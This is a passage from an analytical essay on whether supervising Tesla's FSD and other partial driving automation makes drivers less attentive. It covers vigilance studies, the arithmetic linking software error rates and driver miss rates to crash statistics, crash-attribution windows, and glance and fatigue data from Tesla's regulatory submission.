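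Greenlee told Rice University that the research clearly showed drivers were not staying as alert as they needed to be. But neither experiment included manual driving, during which vigilance also declines. The team added manual driving in a later study, *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2024), which again had drivers use a button during a 40-minute drive. According to *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), there was no significant overall difference between manual and partially automated driving, but performance declined more with automation.

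Together, these results are less one-sided than the title suggests. If the two averages were equal, the steeper decline means that supervisors did better than manual drivers early in the drive and worse later. Supervision might then improve attention on a ten-minute errand and reduce it on a long highway trip. The study does not establish this, because finding no significant difference between the averages does not prove that they were equal.

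Some evidence from real roads suggests that supervising makes drivers less attentive. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan while doing a detection task. Vigilance declined more with partial automation than in manual driving, and the results varied considerably between cars, according to the *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*. Lohani and colleagues had found no average difference in a similar test with 20-minute drives. Detection tasks use an artificial signal, so they only indirectly measure whether drivers would notice a car pulling out.

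### Looking in time and acting late

Lee and colleagues measured braking and steering instead of button presses. In a large moving simulator, 48 experienced drivers drove along a city street at 30 mph, both by hand and with a system that let them take their hands off the wheel. The researchers told the drivers that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard. Each nine-minute drive included three hazards that required action, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and three events that looked similar at first but required no action.

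Eye-tracking glasses showed that drivers looked at the real hazards about equally early in both modes, but they took longer to act when supervising. The delay was about 1.0 second for a pedestrian from the left, 0.6 seconds for one from the right and 1.1 seconds for an oncoming car turning across their path. At 30 mph, a car covers about 13 metres in a second. Drivers typically reacted before the pedestrian on the left stepped out when they were driving by hand, but afterwards when they were supervising. Drivers who were supervising were also less likely to react to pedestrians who walked up to the road and stopped.

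I think this is the most telling of the simulator results, because it separates seeing from responding.

The drives were too short for fatigue to be the cause, and the drivers knew that the car would not intervene. Lee and colleagues suggest that some drivers may still have expected it to respond, and that taking hold of the wheel takes time. The instructions may also have contributed, since participants had to keep the automation on as much as possible. A manual driver can ease off the accelerator with little consequence, but if a supervising driver brakes for a pedestrian who then stops, the driver has switched the system off unnecessarily. Owners of real cars face a similar disincentive to brake.

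Other recent work suggests that where drivers look depends on what else there is to look at. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), Cai, Demir and colleagues tracked the gaze of 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car, with no films or games to occupy them. When the automation was on, participants looked more at a tablet showing the system's status, but the time they spent looking at the scene outside did not differ significantly from manual driving. An earlier study that Cai and colleagues cite, by Pipkorn and colleagues (2024), found that the share of gaze on the road was 75 per cent in manual driving and 41 per cent in automated driving. Drivers in that kind of study had other tasks to do. Neither result transfers directly to Level 2, because Level 3 drivers do not have to supervise.

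### How far the laboratory resembles the road

One reason to doubt that these findings apply to real driving is that the tasks are strange. In the faster version of the 2019 experiment, participants judged 1,200 stopped cars in 40 minutes. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) reviewed experiments on driving vigilance and found that the tasks had little in common with those used to establish the vigilance decrement. They also found that instructions and conditions differed greatly between simulators and real roads.

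The participants were not in danger, either. The radar crews show that a serious purpose does not prevent the decrement, but a submarine they missed was mainly a threat to the ships below, not to them. Fear for their own lives might keep people attentive for longer, and most of these experiments cannot test that.

Roads are also more varied than a clock face, which may help drivers stay attentive. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored six to 36 sources of signals for several hours with little or no decline in performance, although they missed some signals throughout. In another experiment, people's performance held steady on tasks they had practised until the tasks became automatic. Spotting a brake light may be similarly automatic for an experienced driver. But in a different study, people monitoring three displays began to perform worse almost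 at once.

The kind of error also matters, because people detect strong, lasting signals more reliably than faint, brief ones. A sudden swerve is hard to ignore because the driver feels it. When the car fails to slow down for a red light, the driver feels nothing unusual, and the car's behaviour looks normal until it should have started braking. Mackworth's findings may apply better to this second kind of error.

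Many trips are much shorter than the 40-minute simulator drives, and junctions and conversations break up the monotony. These differences help only to a limited extent, because at least half of the usual decline in attention occurs in the first 15 minutes.

A stronger objection is that drivers can adjust how attentive they are to suit road conditions. People watching Mackworth's clock could not predict when the next double step would come, but drivers can relax on an empty highway and concentrate when approaching roadworks, where they know the software struggles. They could then be less attentive on average than in manual driving but more attentive at the riskiest moments. This works only if they can predict where the software will make errors.

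### What each side would need to show

To show that supervision makes drivers less attentive in a way that matters, researchers would need to compare the same people supervising and driving by hand on the same roads. On trips of ordinary length, the drivers would have to respond later or less often when supervising to hazards they had not been warned about. Measuring gaze would not be enough, since Lee's drivers looked in time and still acted late. Researchers would also have to allow for hazards that the software handles correctly, because a driver who does nothing in those cases has made no mistake.

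Supporters of the vigilance effect would need to show that drivers respond sooner or more reliably when supervising than when driving by hand. Reports of effort or a high count of takeovers would not establish that. The advantage would also have to appear in ordinary owners, not just in volunteers selected by a manufacturer, and last through long periods without frightening software mistakes.

Month-long road studies can test whether drivers stay attentive, and crash investigations can show how supervision fails. But crash investigations include only the system errors that ended in a crash. To calculate how often drivers miss dangerous errors, researchers also have to count the ones that drivers corrected in time.

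## What the crash rate of a supervised car measures

Over twelve months, Teslas in North America drove 9.48 billion miles with FSD on and had 1,579 major collisions, according to the October 2026 figures in Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*. That is about one every 6 million miles, compared with about one every 2 million for manually driven Teslas with modern safety features. The figures don't count the collisions that drivers prevented by taking over. Tesla and its critics disagree about what anyone can conclude without that number, partly because they are asking different questions.

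### Tesla's argument for judging the whole system

Tesla's submission to European regulators describes FSD's ability to carry out manoeuvres as only one "pillar" of its safety. The others include driver monitoring, limits on what the system will do, driver education and on-screen warnings. Tesla credits its low collision rates to the whole combination, including the driver's ability to take over. It therefore calls judging FSD on its manoeuvres alone "a fundamental mischaracterization of its safety design".

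This is a good argument for the product that Tesla sells. A Level 2 car always has a driver, so a regulator deciding whether to allow it needs to know how often the car and driver crash together. If a car's software makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles, but so slowly and visibly that drivers miss only one in a thousand, the car will crash once every 10 million miles. A rival whose software errs every million miles, but so abruptly that drivers miss half of the errors, will crash once every 2 million miles. The first car crashes one-fifth as often as the second, even though its software makes 100 times as many dangerous errors per mile.

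Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024) reported that in the last quarter of 2022 there was one crash per 4.85 million miles driven with Autopilot and one per 1.40 million miles without it. It also stated that "the driver is in control of the vehicle at all times". These claims are compatible only if the crash rate describes a driver using Autopilot rather than Autopilot alone.

If driver monitoring helps produce the crash rate, Tesla also has to accept that a system with looser monitoring is a different product, and that the old crash rate may no longer apply to it.

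### What the critics object to

Critics mainly complain that Tesla's executives cite safety figures from supervised driving while promising a car that drives itself. Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* gives several examples, including one from July 2025, when the company's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that FSD being "10x safer" would drive sales. He also compared a subscription to having a personal chauffeur, whose passengers would not expect to take the wheel.

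At a shareholder meeting that November, Musk went further and said Tesla almost felt comfortable letting people text while FSD drove. He said it would allow this within a month or two, after looking closely at "the safety statistics." Those statistics came from drivers Tesla had forbidden to text. By the following May, Tesla had still not allowed texting.

People often move from one claim to the other less explicitly. In April 2026 Musk reposted data that put FSD at about seven times safer than the average American driver and asked, "Did you know Tesla FSD was this good?" *Elon Musk Amplifies Tesla FSD Safety Data as 7x Safer Than Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) notes that the post he quoted acknowledged the need for supervision, but a reader could easily take "this good" as praise for the software.

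In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, compares a supervised car to a teenager learning to drive. Teenagers may practise on public roads with an adult beside them, even though neither is perfect. A clean record from those lessons is a good reason to continue them, but a much weaker reason to give the teenager a licence, because the adult may have prevented several crashes.

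Tesla's defenders can point out that the company has not removed the driver on the basis of these figures. Musk had promised unsupervised personal use in some areas by the end of 2025, but in October 2026 Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave the date as the second quarter of 2027. Even then, owners' cars will drive alone only where Tesla runs its robotaxi service, and Elluswamy hopes to solve the safety problems that require such limits in 2027, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026). Tesla's engineers therefore seem to agree with critics that a car's record under supervision does not show whether it can drive safely without a supervisor.

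### One equation with two unknowns

The crash rate does not settle the matter because the failures that outsiders observe include the product of two rates: how often the automation fails, and how often the supervisor fails to deal with those failures. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) sets out this idea for companies that test prototype cars on public roads with a safety driver, and suggests a similar analysis for advanced systems in ordinary cars.

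Applied to FSD, the reasoning goes like this. Over some distance, the software makes a certain number of dangerous errors, and drivers correct most of them and miss the rest. Other crashes start differently, for example when a lorry hits a Tesla waiting at a red light. Adding the two kinds together and dividing by the distance gives

supervised crash rate = (dangerous errors per mile × miss rate) + other crashes per mile.

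Someone who investigated every crash and picked out those that began with a software error would still learn only the number of dangerous errors multiplied by the share that drivers missed. A hundred dangerous errors with a miss rate of 1 per cent cause one crash, and so do two errors with a miss rate of 50 per cent. Templeton wrote in a January 2026 column for Forbes, which *Self-driving expert on statistics for Waymo, Tesla* (2026) quotes, that a supervised car could be 99.9 per cent of the way to driving alone or 0.1 per cent of the way, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell which.

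This illustrative example takes Tesla's two rates at face value, although researchers dispute how the company calculates and compares them. FSD has one major collision per 6 million miles, or two per 12 million. Suppose that one of those two results from a software error that the driver failed to correct, and the other has another cause. This even split is a guess, since Tesla counts collisions without assigning blame.

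If drivers miss 10 per cent of dangerous errors, one uncorrected error per 12 million miles means the software made ten over that distance. Without a driver, all ten would have ended in crashes. Adding the one crash of another kind gives 11 crashes per 12 million miles, or one every 1.1 million miles. The table shows the same calculation for two other miss rates.

| Miss rate | One dangerous error every | Software alone would crash once every |
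|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120,000 miles | 119,000 miles |
| 10% | 1.2 million miles | 1.1 million miles |
| 50% | 6 million miles | 4 million miles |

A manually driven Tesla has a major collision about every 2 million miles. So the same published figure could come from software that would crash 17 times as often as a human driver or from software that would crash half as often.

The software alone would match a person driving by hand if supervising drivers missed about 20 per cent of its dangerous errors. A person driving by hand has one collision per 2 million miles, or six per 12 million. If one of those six is a crash of another kind, the software can make five dangerous errors over 12 million miles and still match the human driver. Supervising drivers missed one error over that distance, which is one in five. If they miss a smaller share than that, the software makes more than five errors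 and would be worse on its own than a person driving by hand.

The break-even miss rate depends heavily on the assumed even split. If only a tenth of FSD's major collisions were uncorrected software errors, it would be about 5 per cent, and if nine-tenths were, it would be about 31 per cent. Investigators could narrow this range by classifying the crashes, which would be laborious but possible in principle, though they would still need to know the actual miss rate.

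For a given crash record, the more reliably drivers catch errors, the more errors the software must be making. Any evidence Tesla presents that its drivers are highly attentive therefore supports the supervised product but weakens the case for removing the supervisor. If critics are right that drivers are barely watching, and crashes are still rare, the software must be rather good.

### What the miss rate averages over

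The miss rate in the formula depends on the software as well as the driver, because it is an average over the errors the software makes, and some errors are much easier to catch than others. The formula therefore doesn't require the car's failures and the driver's failures to be independent. If thick fog confuses the cameras and also blinds the driver, errors in fog have a high miss rate and raise the average. But it would be wrong to apply a miss rate measured in clear weather to driving in fog.

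This also means the miss rate can change even if drivers' attention stays the same. Suppose the software makes 900 obvious errors a year, of which drivers miss 1 per cent, and 100 subtle ones, of which they miss 20 per cent. That gives 29 crashes. An update then removes 90 per cent of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. Dangerous errors fall by 81 per cent, but crashes fall by only 28 per cent, to about 21, and the average miss rate rises from 3 to 11 per cent. The fall in crashes greatly understates how much the software has improved, and someone who saw the miss rate rise might wrongly conclude that drivers had become complacent.

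A fall in takeovers is similarly ambiguous on its own, because drivers may have less to correct or may be letting more errors go. Tesla makes a better argument in its submission by combining takeovers with the crash rate. Off the highway, FSD's major collision rate fell between 2024 and 2025, and drivers took over less often. Tesla infers from this that the software is improving. Every dangerous error is either corrected or missed, so if corrected and missed errors have both become rarer, there must be fewer dangerous errors in total. But drivers also take over for reasons other than danger, so takeovers might have fallen just because the car now picks better lanes.

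Two former Tesla employees who labelled video for the company told Reuters that they had seen clips of drivers taking over at the last second after FSD failed to recognize pedestrians in crosswalks. The collision count does not include dangerous errors like these, which drivers correct in time. The labellers saw only the clips assigned to them, so their accounts cannot show how common such takeovers are.

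### Does switching it on reduce crashes?

An owner deciding whether to use FSD on the way to work and a regulator deciding whether to permit it both want to know whether switching the system on reduces crashes. The answer should include the driver's contribution, because there will be a driver in the car. The appropriate comparison is between similar drives with the system on and off. Tesla calls this comparison within its own fleet the most direct and statistically valid one, and Koopman also says that the benefit of FSD has to be measured with the system on versus off. They disagree about whether Tesla has made the two groups similar enough.

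Attention can affect the comparison in two ways. If switching FSD on makes a driver more or less attentive, and that changes the risk of a crash, attention is a mediator, a step between cause and effect. If drivers who are already alert are more likely to switch FSD on, attention is a confounder, because it influences both the choice to use FSD and the risk of a crash. An analyst should adjust for confounders but not for mediators.

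For example, suppose a group of drivers would have ten crashes over some distance when driving by hand. With FSD on, they would have four if they stayed as attentive as before, but they relax a little and have six. Switching the system on has reduced their crashes by 40 per cent, which is the figure an owner needs when deciding whether to use it. An analyst who compared only moments when drivers had their eyes on the road might find a reduction of 60 per cent, but that would describe a hypothetical driver who never relaxes.

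If tired people tend to drive by hand, the drivers using FSD will be more alert on average, and FSD will look safer than it is. There may also be a bias that makes FSD look less safe, since Koopman mentions anecdotal reports of drunk people relying on it to drive them home. The comparison should correct for both patterns, because neither is an effect of the software.

If drivers look alert on camera when FSD is on, the system may have made them alert, or they may have switched it on because they already were. The footage would look the same in both cases. Measuring the same person's attention before and after they switch the system on would help distinguish these explanations. Randomly assigning people to drive with or without it would do so more reliably.

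### How safe is the software alone?

A company planning to remove the driver needs a different number, the sum of all the software's dangerous errors, including those a supervisor catches, and the other crashes that would still happen. Everything the supervisor does distorts the estimate of that number, including any extra attention that FSD inspires. If drivers stay ready to brake because they fear the software, that protection disappears when the driver is removed, so the vigilance effect would be a reason to discount the supervised car's safety record.

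Tesla recognizes the difference in its own submission. It trains its European test operators to use FSD with as little human input as possible, and says their figures for events such as hard braking reflect the system's "true performance". This is a sensible way to reduce the driver's influence. The operators drove more than 793,000 miles in eight countries, and Tesla recorded no collisions due to FSD's performance.

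793,000 miles is too short to estimate a crash rate precisely. At the rates Tesla reports for manual driving in North America, its owners would have had only one or two collisions over that distance, probably minor. Even with no collisions, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the true rate is one per 264,000 miles. The operators could also step in when they had to, so the record doesn't quite show how the software would perform alone.

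The illustrative table is not a forecast for a robotaxi either, because it assumes that the software would drive on the same roads and behave the same way without a driver. A company can keep a driverless car off the highway or program it to stop when the software's confidence is low. UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US* (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis mainly use low-speed routes within small zones. An analyst would need to know how often dangerous errors occur under those restrictions, which cannot be learned from the record of owners who drive wherever they like.

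### Would other drivers do as well?

Even someone with no interest in driverless cars may want to apply the crash record of supervised cars to new people or places. After the Dutch authority approved FSD, Tesla policy manager Ivan Komusanac wrote to Swedish regulators that the system could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) reports that these figures were calculated from American data, on the assumption that a Tesla using FSD would replace every vehicle. The estimate therefore also depends on every driver supervising as well as today's FSD users do. The Swedish Transport Agency said it would "look behind headline figures".

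How well a supervised car's crash record predicts its crash rate with less attentive drivers depends on how often the software makes dangerous errors. In the first row of the table, it makes one every 120,000 miles and drivers miss 1 per cent of them. If Tesla let people text and their miss rate rose to 5 per cent, FSD would crash once every 2 million miles, at least as often as a Tesla driven by hand, even though drivers would still catch 19 errors out of 20. In the last row, errors are so rare that even drivers who corrected none of them would crash only once every 4 million miles.

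Tesla cannot tell from Musk's safety statistics which row it is in, so it cannot use them to determine whether texting would be safe. It could find out more by studying the errors that drivers corrected and estimating how many of them a driver looking at a phone would have missed.

### Drivers can be inattentive and still improve the record

Even if supervising makes people less attentive, the crash record understates how good the software is only if supervisors cause more crashes than they prevent. The comparison is with the same car with nobody in the driver's seat, so how well the supervisor drives by hand is irrelevant.

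Suppose the software makes 100 errors that would each cause a crash if nobody corrected them. Its supervisors correct 80, but they also cause five crashes that the software would have avoided. The record therefore shows 25 crashes instead of the 100 there would have been without supervisors. When driving by hand, the same people would have missed only five of 100 similar hazards. The record makes the software look four times better than it is, even though supervising has made the drivers four times as likely to miss a hazard.

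Drivers sometimes create danger themselves. In July 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, confirmed that a Tesla driver had overridden FSD before a fatal crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). A crash like this counts against the supervised system even if the software would have driven on safely.

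Other cases are harder to classify. In a Florida crash that killed Naibel Benavides, a driver using Autopilot ran a stop sign at about 60 mph. By Tesla's account, the system had limited the speed to 45 mph, the driver was holding down the accelerator, and the screen was warning that the car would not brake. That account supports blaming the driver, but the driver also believed that Autopilot was helping, and a jury later awarded $243 million against Tesla, which appealed. Estimates of the software's safety will depend on whether analysts attribute the crash to the driver or count it as a software error that the driver failed to correct.

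Supervisors may eventually cause more crashes than they prevent. If the software made only four dangerous errors, and supervisors corrected two but caused five crashes of their own, removing the supervisors would reduce the total from seven crashes to four. The supervised crash rate would then make the software look worse than it is. Supporters of FSD who believe it has reached this stage need to show that drivers' interventions now do more harm than good. A low supervised crash rate does not show that, because the rate can also be low when drivers are catching many of the software's errors.

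### How a takeover moves risk to the manual column

The formula so far covers only whether a takeover prevents a crash, but a takeover also changes whether the miles that follow are counted as FSD or manual driving. When a driver switches FSD off before a construction zone, the riskiest part of the trip is counted as manual driving, while the easy miles before and after it are counted as FSD.

This can make FSD look safer than manual driving when it isn't. Suppose two fleets each drive 100 million miles, 2 per cent of them on difficult stretches. Both have 0.3 crashes per million miles on easy stretches and 6 on difficult ones, whether the software or a person is driving, so each fleet has about 41 crashes. The first fleet always drives by hand. Drivers in the second use FSD but take over for every difficult stretch. The FSD figures therefore include only easy miles, with 0.3 crashes per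 million. The manual figures combine the first fleet's driving with the second fleet's difficult miles, which raises the manual rate to 0.52. FSD appears to reduce crashes by 43 per cent, although using it has made no difference to safety.

Supervising drivers should take over early when they doubt the software, but the better they are at predicting trouble, the more this distorts the crash statistics. Comparing highways with highways and city streets with city streets would not remove the distortion, because a construction zone is on the same type of road as the miles around it.

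Drivers sometimes take over in the last moments before a crash. Under Tesla's five-second rule, the crash counts as manual if the driver took over more than five seconds before impact, even if they were trying to avoid it. The same is true of a crash caused by a mistake the driver makes six or seven seconds after taking over, while still working out what the other cars are doing.

Even a small number of crashes soon after a takeover from FSD could matter, because far more collisions happen in manual driving. From January to October 2025, Tesla recorded 382 major collisions in North America with FSD on and 12,668 in manual driving with modern safety features. If one in a hundred of the manual collisions had followed a recent takeover, counting them under FSD instead would raise its total by a third and lower the manual total by only 1%. Tesla has the data to check this and could publish the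 totals using windows of 5, 10 and 30 seconds after a takeover.

No single window will assign every crash correctly. A longer one could count crashes that FSD did not cause, such as when a driver takes over, drives normally for 25 seconds and then hits a kerb while reaching for a coffee. The five-second rule can also count a driver's mistake as a software failure, such as when someone panics at a harmless manoeuvre, grabs the wheel and swerves into a barrier.

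Counting whole trips would avoid much of the problem. An analyst could compare trips on which the driver used FSD with similar trips driven entirely by hand, and include any manual stretches of the FSD trips in the FSD group. Medical researchers do something similar when they count patients who stop taking a drug as part of the group that was offered it. In the example of the two fleets, this method would correctly count 41 crashes in each. It would not show how FSD would have handled the construction zones, because a person drove through all of them.

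## Where drivers look and what they do with the system on

Most studies that film drivers on ordinary roads find that they look away for longer when partial automation is on. Tesla's submission to European regulators suggests the opposite. In its data, drivers using FSD checked around the car more often before a lane change than when driving by hand, and showed signs of fatigue on highways a third as often. They also rarely got a warning just before a lane change. These studies used different cars, drivers and definitions of paying attention.

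### Glances before and after switching Autopilot off

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) compares where Tesla drivers looked before and after they switched Autopilot off. It uses 290 non-emergency cases on highways, recorded in a long-running Massachusetts Institute of Technology project.

With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time. Their longest and most frequent glances away were downward, for example to a phone, their lap or the controls in the centre of the dashboard. *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds*, an article on Cars.com, reports that 22 per cent of these glances lasted more than two seconds, compared with 4 per cent in manual driving. Drivers also made fewer driving-related glances, such as to the mirrors, and did not compensate by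 looking at the road ahead for longer.

This design has the advantage of comparing the same person in the same car on nearly the same stretch of road. But the drivers chose when to switch Autopilot off. Someone who takes over to leave the highway has a reason to look around carefully for the next few seconds, so the manual periods may show drivers at their most attentive and exaggerate the difference. Drivers may also start to look up shortly before they take over, which would make the difference look smaller.

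Some of the long glances could have been part of supervising, since a supervisor has reason to check what the car has detected. CleanTechnica (2021) objected to headlines about the study because a change in glances does not automatically mean distraction. That defence is rather weak here because the project filmed Model S and Model X cars, as Electrek reports, and those have a separate display for this purpose behind the steering wheel. The age of the data is a better reason for caution. Tesla began using cabin cameras to detect inattention only in 2021, so the cars in the study probably monitored drivers only through the steering-wheel sensor.

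### Longer looks at the touchscreen

Studies of other cars mostly agree with the Autopilot result. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (Ebel, Berger and colleagues, 2022) summarizes several of them. The Virginia Connected Corridors study recorded everyday driving in Level 2 cars and found that drivers spent less time looking at driving-related tasks when the automation was on. Noble and colleagues found that drivers were more likely to look away for over two seconds, but that average glance length did not change significantly. Both can be true, because a few very long glances hardly affect an average.

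Ebel and colleagues examined what happens when drivers use the touchscreen. Over three months, more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars logged every touch, while a camera behind the steering wheel recorded glances at the screen. The researchers counted touches less than ten seconds apart as one spell of use, and kept the 10,139 spells in which the car was moving and the driver was alone. Drivers were steering and controlling the speed themselves in 8,655 of these spells, using cruise control alone in 770, and using both cruise control and lane centring in 714.

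With both systems on, the average glance at the screen was 20 per cent longer than in manual driving, and the odds of a glance of more than two seconds were 3.6 times as high. In the researchers' model, the probability that a typical spell included one rose from about 28 per cent to about 59 per cent. Drivers were also more likely to use the map or scroll through a list, which both take a lot of looking, but no more likely to press a simple button.

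On bends at more than 100 km/h, the average glance at the screen was 47 per cent longer with lane centring and cruise control than with cruise control alone. Drivers seem to have given the screen the attention they no longer needed for steering, which supports the idea that automation frees effort that drivers then use elsewhere. However, the study had little data for some of these conditions.

The drivers were Mercedes employees with a special licence for prototypes, and may have trusted the system more than most owners would. The data start when a driver touches the screen, so they show how people behave while using it, but not whether automation makes them use it more often per mile. The researchers also left out every period in which the automation turned on or off, which excluded any case where a driver looked up from the screen, saw a problem and braked.

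The danger of a long glance away from the road depends on whether the system is on. A person driving by hand who looks away for three seconds may drift out of the lane, which working lane centring prevents. With automation on, the glance is dangerous mainly if the software makes an error during it. Drivers may therefore be right that they can safely look away for longer with the system on, but this depends on how often the software fails, which they cannot see.

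### Checks before a lane change

Drivers should check for vehicles in the lane they are about to enter whether they are supervising the system or driving by hand, so lane changes are useful for comparing the two. Tesla analyzed 28,307 lane changes by its engineering cars in Europe, 12,294 by hand and 16,013 with FSD. Software used the cabin camera to estimate where the driver was looking ten times a second during the five seconds before the car reached the lane line. Tesla calculated the share of lane changes in which the driver looked at least once at a side mirror, a side window, the rear-view mirror or the car's screen.

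| Direction of lane change | At least one check, by hand | At least one check, with FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 90.7% | 92.4% |
| Right | 81.4% | 91.8% |

Drivers made no check in 18.6 per cent of lane changes to the right by hand and 8.2 per cent of those with FSD. Tesla concludes that FSD "enhances rather than reduces situational awareness". It adds that drivers using FSD tended to check earlier, looked down less and, in most situations, looked longer towards the side the car was moving to.

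The people in this study test the software for a living. They have a stronger reason to watch FSD than an owner commuting to work does, and may drive less carefully themselves between tests. Tesla says it found consistent results among untrained people on demonstration drives, but those people were presumably new to FSD and knew that Tesla was interested in how they used it.

Counting the screen as a check is also questionable. It can show nearby vehicles, so looking at it may be a real check, but it also shows the route and the music. Supervisors, unlike manual drivers, may also look at it to find out why the car has started indicating. *Does Eyeglance Affect Lane Change Safety*, a Virginia Tech study, lists the areas that matter for a lane change as the mirrors, the side windows, the windscreen and the view over the shoulder, and doesn't mention a centre screen. In a left-hand-drive Tesla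 the screen is to the driver's right, and the large gap between FSD and manual driving appears only on moves to the right. This may be a coincidence. Tesla could test whether glances at the screen explain the gap by recalculating the figures without them.

The test is also easy to pass. Five seconds before reaching the line, drivers were already looking at one of the four places in 21 to 26 per cent of cases. Some drivers would have looked at one during the next five seconds even if the car had stayed in its lane. Applying the same test to stretches without a lane change would show how many drivers do this.

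Noonan, Gershon and colleagues at MIT got a different result with Tesla's earlier system, which changes lanes when the driver prompts it. In *Visual Attention Patterns in Automated and Manual Lane Change Maneuvers* (2023), they examined 2,473 highway lane changes in everyday driving. Drivers looked into the next lane and over their shoulder less often when the car changed lanes than when they did it by hand, and they looked at the rear-view mirror more. Before lane changes to leave the highway, however, they looked into the next lane more often if the automation was steering.

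Tesla's figures and Noonan's could both be right, because Tesla counts a driver who only glances at the rear-view mirror the same as one who checks the mirrors, the window and the blind spot. If supervising leads people to replace several careful looks with one quick look, the share who make at least one check could stay the same or rise. Losing the other looks matters for safety because a rear-view mirror may not show a car that is almost alongside.

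Noonan's comparison also has a weakness, because drivers decide which lane changes to leave to the car. *Characterizing the use of Tesla's Auto Lane Change Feature in Driver-Initiated Maneuvers* (2022) covers 5,154 lane changes by 19 drivers, who made most of them by hand even though they drove more with Autopilot than without it. If they made the harder lane changes by hand, they would have needed to look around more during those, whatever effect the automation had.

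The best independent evidence for attentive supervisors comes from Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system. *Do Drivers Pay Attention during Highway-Based Automated Lane Changes* (Llaneras, Glaser and Glaser, 2024) reports on 12 people around Washington, D.C., who each borrowed an equipped car for ten days. The system attempted 698 lane changes, 510 that it initiated and 188 that the driver commanded. Drivers checked a mirror or looked over their shoulder for nearly all of them, and the number and length of these checks did not differ significantly from those in manual lane changes. Drivers kept checking throughout the ten days.

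Twelve drivers are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and they knew they were in a study. Still, this result and Tesla's together make it plausible that many supervisors stay attentive during lane changes. Super Cruise also tracks the driver's eyes with a camera, which the cars in the older Autopilot recordings probably did not do. But lane changes are unusually easy to supervise, because the indicator comes on, the manoeuvre takes a few seconds, and the driver knows what to look for. Many software errors happen without such warning, and a driver who is attentive during lane changes may be reading messages between them.

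### How often the car warns its driver

Tesla also counted warnings to drivers before the 513 million lane changes that its cars in North America made with FSD on between 6 October and 5 December 2025. In 2.5 per cent of these lane changes, the driver had received a request in the previous seven seconds to look at the road or put hands on the wheel. Only 0.6 per cent followed a request to look at the road, so at least three-quarters of the drivers who were warned had only been asked to put hands on the wheel.

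These percentages, which Tesla describes as evidence of high attentiveness, are small partly because each covers only seven seconds. If warnings are as likely during lane changes as at other times, and each is brief, a 2.5 per cent chance in seven seconds means about one warning every five minutes. A 0.6 per cent chance means about one request to look at the road every 20 minutes.

Tesla gives no equivalent figure for manual driving, so the warnings cannot show whether FSD makes drivers more or less attentive. Counting the separate distraction alerts from manual driving would not solve this, because any difference could come from the two alert systems as well as from the two groups of drivers.

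The number of warnings also depends on how long a driver can look away before one appears. Suppose that drivers are looking away before ten of every hundred lane changes, and that they have looked away for three seconds in six cases, eight seconds in three and 20 seconds in one. For the same driver behaviour, a system that warns after five seconds will flag four lane changes, while one that warns after 15 seconds will flag only one.

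This is a practical problem because Tesla keeps changing the threshold. According to Teslarati, Musk confirmed in 2026 that version 14.3.3 of FSD would warn drivers much less. When the site tested that version in June, its driver browsed music on the screen for about 31 seconds before a warning in the Hurry profile, and scrolled on a phone for about 80 seconds without one in the more relaxed Standard profile. Tesla collected its lane-change data months before these tests, when the thresholds may have been stricter. But if it repeated the count with the newer software, the percentage could fall simply because the threshold had loosened.

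Drivers can also learn to avoid warnings without watching the road more. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, a study of 14 new Autopilot users, escalating warnings became less common over a month even as drivers spent more time looking away.

Tesla cites the 2.5 per cent figure in asking European regulators to let FSD start a manoeuvre even if the system has just detected that the driver is distracted. The total also matters for that decision, and 2.5 per cent of 513 million is about 13 million lane changes in two months. Tesla recorded no major collisions during FSD lane changes over most of that period. That counts in favour of letting the software change lanes in these circumstances, but it is evidence about the software and the traffic rather than about how closely drivers were watching.

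### Do drivers tire less with FSD on?

On North American highways in 2025, Tesla recorded 701 fatigue events in 1.58 million miles with FSD on and 2,744 in 2.05 million miles of manual driving. The rates are 0.44 and 1.34 per 1,000 miles, an incidence rate ratio of 0.33. Tesla says this is because FSD makes driving less mentally demanding, but Vasta and Biondi's pooled results showed no significant reduction in workload.

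Much depends on what Tesla counted as a fatigue event. Tesla says that its driver monitoring system detected these events, and its list of safety features links the study to a drowsiness warning. According to *Driver Drowsiness Warning*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual, the warning is based on patterns in the driver's attentiveness and in "driving behavior". Tesla uses the camera to check for signs such as yawns and rapid blinks, according to Fortune (2023). Electrek (2023) reported that Green, a hacker who studies Tesla's software, found indications that Tesla also planned to assess drivers in manual driving by how well they kept to the centre of the lane and how often lane-keeping assistance had recently stepped in.

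When FSD is steering, a sleepy driver does not make the car wander in its lane. A detector that relies partly on steering would find fewer sleepy drivers with FSD on, even if drivers using it were just as sleepy as those driving by hand. Volvo Cars' *Driver alert* warns that features that help with lane position can compensate for the poor manoeuvring that would otherwise reveal an unfocused driver.

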